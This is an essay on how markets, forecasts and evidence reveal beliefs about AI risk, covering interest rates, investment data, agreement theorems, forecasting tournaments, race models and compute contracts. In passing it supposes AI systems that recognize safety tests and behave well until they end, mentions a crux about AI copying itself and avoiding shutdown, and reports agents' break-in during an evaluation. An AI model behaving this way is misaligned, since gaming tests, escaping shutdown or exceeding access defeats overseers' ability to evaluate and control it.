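- Most of the gains may go to people who already own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The households whose saving sets that rate may expect to consume less.
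- Caballero argues that the gains will go to wealthy households that save a lot, which increases demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth would make US government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 0.7 points.

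Kung and Paron's figures imply that only about 0.013 points of extra growth would account for the 0.09-point fall they cite. The same kind of evidence can therefore imply slightly slower growth in one model and slightly faster growth in another. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring US government debt against default, which is weak evidence against the debt explanation, although that explanation also works through lower inflation.

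Ownership may matter. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of closed models. This fits the first explanation in the list if downloadable models spread the gains more widely. None of the explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even these releases were good news by other measures.

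### What the spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They are expected to invest $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will invest $1,090 billion in 2027.

They infer the companies' beliefs as follows:

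1. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment.
2. They will spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. After replacing worn-out equipment, that is enough to raise their stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times the original.
3. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. Companies that want 2.7 times as much must therefore believe that AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

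Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years after 2027. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so it isn't a belief they inferred from the data.

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even booms this large barely affect interest rates in their model. At a typical level of risk aversion, the safe rate rises only from 3.6% to at most 4.2%, because uncertainty about the booms makes people save more, which holds the rate down. If the model is right, the low rates of 2022 were weaker evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues thought.

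The calculation can't show whether companies are investing too much, because it assumes that together they are not destroying value. If the companies had spent twice as much, the same formula would have given a boom of about 4.9 instead of 2.7. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, and that each company may be building for customers that only one of them can win. Treating each company as the sole survivor gives a boom ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

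Developers can also spend out of fear, so an economist who assumed that every investment at least breaks even would mistake Tan's two racing developers for optimists. Spending doesn't reveal what a company thinks about harm to outsiders either, because that harm doesn't reduce its profit.

### What fund managers say and what companies say

Bank of America asks fund managers directly whether companies invest too much. 鍾's *美銀調查* reports that a net 20% said yes in November 2025, the highest figure since the data began in 2005. A year later, the figure was 38%. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* describes the question as covering capital spending in general, so the answers may not all concern AI. But 52% of managers also expected one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in investment within six months, up from 30% in October.

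The managers' holdings showed less pessimism than their survey answers. More managers were still overweight in technology stocks than underweight, and they kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash, a level that counts as a sign of excessive optimism in the bank's own model. The holdings and the answers may be consistent, because a manager can think a company is wasting money and still expect its shares to rise, or fear falling behind competitors who own them. The survey at least records doubts that traders may not act on, including those of managers who cannot sell short. But its questions are about spending, so a manager who worried only about extinction would have no obvious way to say so.

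Companies sound more confident. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measures their enthusiasm for AI from their earnings calls. It scores each call by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words in sentences about AI, then dividing by the total number of sentences. By the third quarter of 2025, almost 25% of listed US companies scored well above the long-run average, up from nearly none in 2016.

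These enthusiastic companies accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending since the start of 2024, but most of them contributed little to it. Their physical investment grew 11% in 2025, and the very largest companies, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, contributed 10 of those 11 percentage points. Enthusiasm alone evidently doesn't lead a company to build much. The spending may also cause the enthusiasm, because managers who have just committed billions to data centers have good reason to sound positive when investors ask about them.

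### Which beliefs each measure can detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on policy or milestones | Whether traders expect a specific event | Whether the price reflects the event's probability or the value of money if it happens |
| Long-term real rates | Widespread expectations of explosive growth or extinction soon | Which of the two people expect, or a small risk spread over decades |
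| Bond yields around model releases | Whether investors think AI news matters beyond AI companies | Whether they expect faster or slower growth |
| Company spending | How much managers think it pays to build | Whether they are right, or are building out of fear of rivals |
| Fund manager surveys | Doubts about the returns on investment | Fear of catastrophe |
| Earnings calls | Public enthusiasm | Private doubts |

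None of these measures would detect a moderate fear of extinction. A saver who puts the chance at 5% over 30 years has almost the same reasons to save as one who puts it at zero, and neither has a good way to bet on the outcome. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence that investors dismiss the danger, but better evidence that few wealthy people expect extinction within the next few years.

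## Whether evidence brings beliefs together

Markets may not reflect fears of catastrophe, but people can tell each other how worried they are and why. Developers, investors and critics would reach the same estimate just by talking if they started from the same prior and reasoned well. But if they interpret the same evidence differently, more evidence may leave their disagreement unchanged or widen it.

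### Why people with a common prior can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge (in the sense used in the no-trade theorem). This holds even if they have quite different evidence.

In Aumann's example, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to 1/2.

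For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that a developer puts the probability that a system is dangerous at q₁ and an evaluator puts it at q₂. The developer's evidence leads to q₁ in every situation that is still possible given what they commonly know, so the average over those situations is q₁. The evaluator's evidence leads to q₂ in each of these situations, so the evaluator's average is q₂. With a common prior, the two averages are the same, so q₁ = q₂.

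It isn't enough for each person to know the other's figure. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which could be four conditions an AI system might be in:

| Condition | Dangerous? | What the developer knows | What the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | No | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 or 4 | 4 |

If condition 1 is true, the developer puts the chance of danger at 1/2 and the evaluator puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure without asking. They still disagree because the evaluator can't tell whether the developer knows the evaluator's figure. A developer who knew only that condition 3 or 4 was true would have thought the evaluator's figure might be either 1/3 or 1.

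They can settle the matter by talking:

1. The evaluator says 1/3, which tells the developer that condition 4 is false.
2. A developer who knew "3 or 4" would now be sure of 3 and put the danger at zero. This developer repeats 1/2.
3. The evaluator infers that the developer knows "1 or 2", and moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such a conversation always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each can have only finitely many different pieces of evidence. They also constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for any chosen number of rounds, then agree in the next round.

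A developer and an evaluator who share only their probability estimates can agree on a worse estimate than they would reach by sharing their evidence. Suppose a system is dangerous if exactly one of two independent faults is present, and each fault has a 50% chance. The developer knows whether the first fault is present, and the evaluator knows whether the second is. Both will say 50% whatever they have seen, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although their combined evidence would show whether the system is dangerous. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. Normally, different evidence leads to different estimates, and exchanging exact probabilities once gives the same result as pooling all the evidence.

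Real people seldom state exact probabilities. Amodei's "possibly above 10%" gives a listener much less information than 11.3% would. People also have to trust each other's honesty and reasoning, and Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other still disagree strongly. He suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias in handling evidence, or that they never had a common prior, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

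### Long runs of shared evidence

The beliefs of people with different priors may still converge if they watch the same events for long enough. Suppose an optimist puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 10% and a pessimist puts it at 50%. Both think that a safe system passes a safety test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, and that repeated tests are independent. Every pass then divides each person's odds of danger by three.

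| Tests passed in a row | Optimist's estimate of danger | Pessimist's estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.4% |

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Its main condition, according to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, is *absolute continuity*, which here means that the optimist gives some probability to every course of events that the pessimist thinks possible. The pessimist can then be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will converge. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the optimist can be certain of this too.

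Someone who is certain that AI systems will never pursue goals of their own does not meet the condition, since no observation can raise a probability of zero. Most people in the debate are less certain. The more important limitation is that the theorem covers only forecasts of what people will observe, such as how many systems will pass a test. Two people can agree completely on those forecasts and still disagree about whether the systems are dangerous.

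### A test that widens the gap

Now suppose the pessimist thinks dangerous systems also pass the test 90% of the time, perhaps because they can recognize a test and behave well until it ends. The optimist interprets the test as before.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| After a pass | 3.6% | 50% | 46 points |
| After a failure | 44% | 50% | 6 points |

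A pass lowers the optimist's estimate of danger from 10% to (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 3.6%. The pessimist's estimate stays the same, because for the pessimist the result has no bearing on danger. A pass is the most likely result, and it moves them further apart even though both reason correctly from the same evidence.

The pessimist expects the system to pass nine times out of ten whether or not it is dangerous, and so expects testing to lower the optimist's estimate from 10% to 7.6% on average for no good reason. The pessimist may therefore oppose a testing program that the optimist sincerely sees as a way to settle the argument.

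More tests widen the disagreement. If the system passes 18 out of 20, the optimist will put the danger at about one in 70 million, while the pessimist stays at 50%. Both now give it a 90% chance of passing the next test, so their forecasts have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. The investors in the earlier resale example disagreed in the same way about a signal of AI demand.

Developers and investors would make more progress by arguing about the test, because they disagree about how often dangerous systems pass it. Hiding a known fault in a system and seeing whether the test caught it would give evidence about that rate.

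### When a small doubt is enough

The pessimist in this example is certain that the test is useless. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a very small doubt about how to interpret evidence can keep people disagreeing forever.

Here is a version of their example. The optimist puts the danger at one-third and the pessimist at two-thirds. The optimist expects safe systems to pass about 90% of tests and dangerous ones about 10%. The pessimist expects 85% and 15%. Each is 99% sure of these figures to within one percentage point, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that any pass rate is equally likely, whether the system is safe or dangerous. After a very long series of tests, they believe the following:

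| Pass rate | Optimist's estimate of danger | Pessimist's estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 0 | 67% |
| 85% | 33% | Almost 0 |
| 15% | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| Anything else | 33% | 67% |

If the system passes 90% of the time, that is exactly the rate the optimist expects from a safe system. The pessimist doesn't expect that rate from either a safe or a dangerous system, so they conclude that the test doesn't measure safety and return to their original estimate. Before the tests begin, each is about 99% sure that they will learn the truth and equally sure that the other won't. Their final estimates are always at least a third apart.

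If a system does slightly too well on a test, people can lose faith in the test. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this idea with the example of inspectors who suspect a country of having a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but if the inspectors found it in every building, they would begin to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if an AI system passed all of 2,000 difficult tests, evaluators might wonder whether it could tell when they were testing it.

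Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any standard model of learning, some form of tiny doubt, though not necessarily every form, will produce lasting disagreement. In one family of cases, disagreement survives if the probabilities people give to pass rates fall slowly as those rates get further from the one they expect, and disappears if the probabilities fall as quickly as in a normal distribution. They also found that when the doubt is small enough, people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate.

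That long middle period matters more for AI than the infinite future, because developers release new systems every few months and no system faces an endless series of identical tests. So in practice, large, open disagreement about what tests mean is a bigger obstacle than the tiny doubts in this theorem.

### What happened when forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tested whether argument brings people's views on AI closer together. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes how the participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

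*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a forecasting tournament in which evidence did little to change minds. The AI experts ended the tournament thinking human extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did, although the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Rosenberg and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The figures are group medians.

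| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI better than people at almost all paid mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

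The gap shrank by about a fifth, but not all of that change came from argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Field suspected that skeptics hadn't encountered the arguments about AI risk. The skeptics in this project had spent a median of 80 hours on them, could summarize them well, and hardly changed their minds. But the project had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence of how persuadable a typical expert is. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants came through the effective altruism community and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

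The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5. The concerned group most wanted evidence about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the skeptics most wanted evidence about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power.

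Waiting will not help much either. Suppose the concerned group gives a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and the skeptics give almost none. If no catastrophe has happened by then, an onlooker who found the two views equally credible should lower the probability of the concerned view from 50% to about 49%. Past accuracy is no better a guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 2022 forecasts on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

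### What experts believed in spring 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel forecast several kinds of harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimates of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

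| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two experts accept the 2050 figures and consider only these two scenarios. If one puts the chance of rapid progress at 20% and the other at 80%, their overall estimates will be 1.8% and 4.2%. Watching AI improve for a few years could bring their estimates together even if they learned nothing new about safety.

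The experts and superforecasters were closer on smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. These are also the forecasts that events can correct. If no such disaster has happened by 2035, or several have, both groups will have a reason to revise their views of larger ones.

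Another exercise suggests that discussion leaves people divided about which dangers matter most. The 272 experts mentioned at the beginning rated 24 areas of risk over three rounds in late 2025, and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. Even so, only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). If they had each picked three areas at random, each area would have got 12.5%.

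### After the incidents of summer 2026

A few weeks after the panel answered, OpenAI disclosed the July break-in by its agents. The researchers running the evaluation hadn't known about it. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, people who expect a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years but were now back at the center of it.

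People can pay attention to a risk without changing their beliefs about it, and the published estimates from before and after the incidents are hard to compare. In the spring, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a dashboard of AI models' forecasts. In October, Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reported that the dashboard put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These later figures come from AI models, so they can't show whether the experts had changed their minds.

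The incidents had the same weakness as the safety test. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. One thinks such a break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and raises their estimate to 14%. The other thinks careless test setups would lead to break-ins in either world, and stays at 5%.

Beliefs changed more after METR's report of November 5 on how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several researchers who had long been worried and now feared a disaster much sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that one would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Some former skeptics had also partly changed their views. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are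 (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued in October, says that current estimates of extinction risk are no more rigorous than those of 2024. Someone who takes that view has little reason to change their mind because other people's estimates have changed.

Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters should have changed their estimates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were going. This reasoning is sound if the forecasters believed the companies. Suppose a forecaster would put the danger at 20% if METR confirmed the speedup and at 5% if it didn't. If the forecaster is 90% sure that METR will confirm it, the estimate should already be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5%. A forecaster whose estimate jumps a lot after the report either doubted the companies or hadn't thought it through.

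### What developers know and outsiders don't

Developers see their systems' test results, failures and rate of progress long before anyone else. If outsiders shared a developer's prior and trusted it, the developer could simply announce its estimate of the danger. But outsiders know that a developer profits from appearing safe, so they want to see the evidence.

METR's report shows how hard that is to arrange. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from the published version. According to Mother Jones, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the data proprietary and said it could have helped competitors speed up their research. One skeptic of very rapid AI progress thought the report was missing too much to be convincing. Critics also doubted whether METR could be a check on a company that controls its access.

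A developer's silence about its test results is hard to interpret because developers can have more than one reason for secrecy. Suppose half of developers have reassuring results and half have alarming ones, and those with alarming results never publish them. If those with reassuring results always published, any silent developer would have alarming results. But if 60% of the developers with reassuring results also keep quiet, to protect trade secrets, the chance that a silent developer has alarming results is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%. Legitimate secrecy makes alarming results easier to hide, which is one argument for mandatory testing.

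Publishing evidence can also cause harm. Detailed evidence that a model can help make a weapon may show readers how to use the model to make one. And a developer that reports an alarming result first may lose customers to rivals that found the same result and didn't report it.

Private evidence can also explain why two developers each think their own system is safer. A developer knows its own precautions but can only guess at its rival's. If they shared their evidence and agreed on what it meant, at least one would have to give up that belief.

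### When people copy each other

Outsiders who can't see a developer's evidence can still see what the developer does. Suppose developers decide one after another whether to release a new kind of system. Each starts out believing there is a 50% chance that release is safe, then runs a private test that gives the right answer two times out of three. Each sees the earlier developers' decisions but not their test results.

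The first developer follows its own test. The second does too, even if its result conflicts with the first developer's choice, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If both release, the third developer can infer that both tests were favorable. Even if its own test is unfavorable, the evidence favors release by two to one, so it releases too. Later developers therefore can't infer its test result from its decision. This leaves the fourth developer in the same position as the third, and it and every developer after it also release.

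Economists call this an *information cascade*. If release is dangerous, the first two tests are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. If the two disagree, the process starts again with the next pair. The industry therefore settles on the wrong choice one time in five, however many developers there are. If 21 developers had pooled their results and followed the majority result, they would have been wrong about 6% of the time.

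The cascade in this example forms even though everyone is rational and has an ordinary prior, because a release looks the same whether the developer is 51% or 99% confident. People who exchange probabilities, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis assume, avoid this problem because a probability shows how strong the evidence is. A cascade is also fragile. If the fifth and sixth developers each published an unfavorable test, the two results would cancel out everything the industry had learned from the first two releases.

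Beliefs can also spread between peers. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both the skeptics and the concerned was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think the more likely explanation is that people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information, though some may just want to fit in.

Following well-informed peers is reasonable, but people who do so can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose five researchers read one report and each triples their odds of a catastrophe. A sixth person who starts at 5% and also finds the report convincing should move to 14%, but would move to 93% if they treated the five changes of mind as five separate discoveries. Many of the people who warned of the danger in November 2026 belong to a small community and were reacting to the same METR report, so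 their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Agreement among investors is also weaker evidence when they take comfort from each other's spending.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the danger

The evidence discussed so far is about how dangerous AI is. Developers also learn how far their rivals have progressed, which can affect safety even if everyone agrees about the danger. In Tan's model, learning that AI is more dangerous makes a developer less willing to race. News that a rival is close behind can make it more willing.

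*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

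They compare three cases. In the first, no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Range of ability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Own ability only | Everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
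| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing are the most careful, because each has an even chance of winning and giving up safety would spoil a prize it might well have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk.

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up would rather give up all precautions than lose, so with a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

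Full information is therefore dangerous when the leaders are close. Under private information, when teams know only their own ability, the danger is greatest if a weak team wins, which happens only if every other team is weak too. This quickly becomes unlikely as the range of ability grows, so full information is worse in the second and fourth rows. In the third row, losing is less painful and ability varies less, and full information is safer than private information.

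The "no information" case seemed realistic to Armstrong and colleagues in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It is much less realistic now that developers publish benchmark scores with every release.

### How much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best-placed team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model, limit it to two countries, and add luck. If the countries' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

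e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where the e here is the mathematical constant and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

In their model, making abilities public leads countries that discover they are far apart to compete less, and countries that discover they are close to cut corners on safety. The second effect is stronger only if the race is decisive enough and enmity is high. In their main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that. If luck plays a large part, two evenly matched rivals gain little by giving up safety, so knowing that they are close does less harm.

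As in the earlier model, countries are at least as safe when they know nobody's ability as when each knows only its own. The danger also rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each country then bears the disadvantage of its own caution alone but shares the benefit. Suppose nobody knows any abilities, enmity is 0.9, and the two countries' precautions count equally. Each country then chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would have been completely safe in that case.

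Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these results with races from the Cold War:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities private | South Africa's secret nuclear program: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Abilities public | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four years later, the United States had over 1,000. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States hurried a satellite program it had been content to let run behind schedule. These cases show how the model might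 work, but the researchers picked them to fit its four combinations, so they aren't a test of it.

People dispute the facts that determine whether openness about progress would make AI safer. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If small leads are decisive, public information does the most harm when developers are this close. Arbel and Tokson's view that leads in AI are small and temporary implies a less decisive race, in which openness is safer. How decisive the race is may also change over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that physicists published important results on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The physicists became secretive as success began to look certain.

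Neither model includes disagreement about danger or any way to learn about danger, so neither supports hiding safety results. But the same evidence can be about both danger and progress. A developer that shows its model can break into computer networks warns the public and shows rivals how capable the model is. METR's report gave outsiders a reason to worry about the speed of AI research and showed every competitor how fast Anthropic was moving.

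## How hard the commitments are to undo

People who change their minds about AI can act on it only if they can still undo their earlier decisions. A fund manager can sell shares in a day, but a developer that has promised to rent computing power until 2036 may have to keep paying for it even if the customers never come.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 180 if demand arrives and 40 if it doesn't. An optimist who thinks demand has a 70% chance of arriving expects to gain 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 40 − 100 = 38 by building now. If the optimist can wait to see whether demand arrives and build only if it does, the expected gain is 0.7 × 80 = 56. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is built around this comparison. A company that can invest later holds something like a stock option, and it gives that option up when it invests. Here waiting adds 18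 to the expected gain, which is the 30% chance of failure times the loss of 60 that waiting avoids.

A pessimist who gives the project a 30% chance of success expects −18 from building now and 24 from waiting. The two disagree about whether building now is worth the cost, but both should wait.

But if the optimist might lose the project to a rival while waiting, building now is better once the chance of losing it is above 1 − 38/56, or about 32%.

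| Chance of success | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting | Chance of losing the project that justifies building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −18 | 24 | None |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| 70% | 38 | 56 | 32% |
| 90% | 66 | 72 | 8% |

Even a slight fear of rivals is therefore enough to make very confident developers commit early. The example also assumes that news about demand arrives whether or not anyone builds. If companies can learn about demand only by serving customers, at least one of them has to build before demand is known.

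A right to cancel can give a developer some of the benefits of waiting, but it shifts part of the potential loss to someone else. Suppose a supplier builds the project and lets the developer cancel for a fee of 20. If demand doesn't arrive, the supplier loses the other 40. A supplier who also puts the chance of success at 70% will want a profit of about 17 if the project succeeds to make up for that risk, and the developer's expected gain is 38 again. A supplier who puts the chance at 90% will accept a profit of about 4, which raises the developer's expected gain to 47. So cancellation rights are cheap when suppliers are more optimistic than their customers or can easily find another customer.

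### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Published totals for AI spending differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different companies. The figures below are in billions.

| Estimate | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, October | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 720–740 | "Meaningfully more" (Amazon) |
| Analysts' forecasts, mid-2026 | The same four | 757 | 920 |
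| Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle | 755 | 1,090 |
| Bank of America | Largest cloud companies | – | Up to 1,163 |
| UBS | A wider group, including SpaceX and specialist cloud companies | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. Barchart gives the analysts' forecasts, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives Bank of America's. According to Asianet Newsable, the four companies and SpaceX make up 80% of UBS's total and the specialists about 8%. The totals also differ in what they count. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about 65% of its capital spending in the third quarter, and not all of the rest goes to AI.

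Most of this spending is only planned, and companies can change their plans. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Orders for next year's chips are probably the easiest to postpone. But some of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not started.

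If demand falls short, shareholders of the big cloud companies take most of the loss, because these companies pay for much of the construction from their own profits. The companies can use spare chips for their own products and hold empty buildings until they find tenants. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, and servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter.

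The four companies also have less room for mistakes than they did. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, was $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than in the previous year. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

### Anthropic's contracts

Developers mostly rent their computing power. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that purchase commitments and leases together came to $900.9 billion in the November 10 version of the filing, slightly more than the $895 billion in the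 previous version. The table shows the largest contracts for which the October filing states an amount.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
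| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale breaks the contract or misses its targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Mostly if Lambda can't lease a building in time |

The size of a contract is a poor guide to how hard it is to leave. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimums even if it uses less. Its contract with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is larger than either, but Anthropic could leave after the initial periods end in January and March for roughly $9 billion, about three months of payments at the full-delivery rate of about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceXAI, a competitor, can also give notice, so it could take the chips back when Anthropic needs them most.

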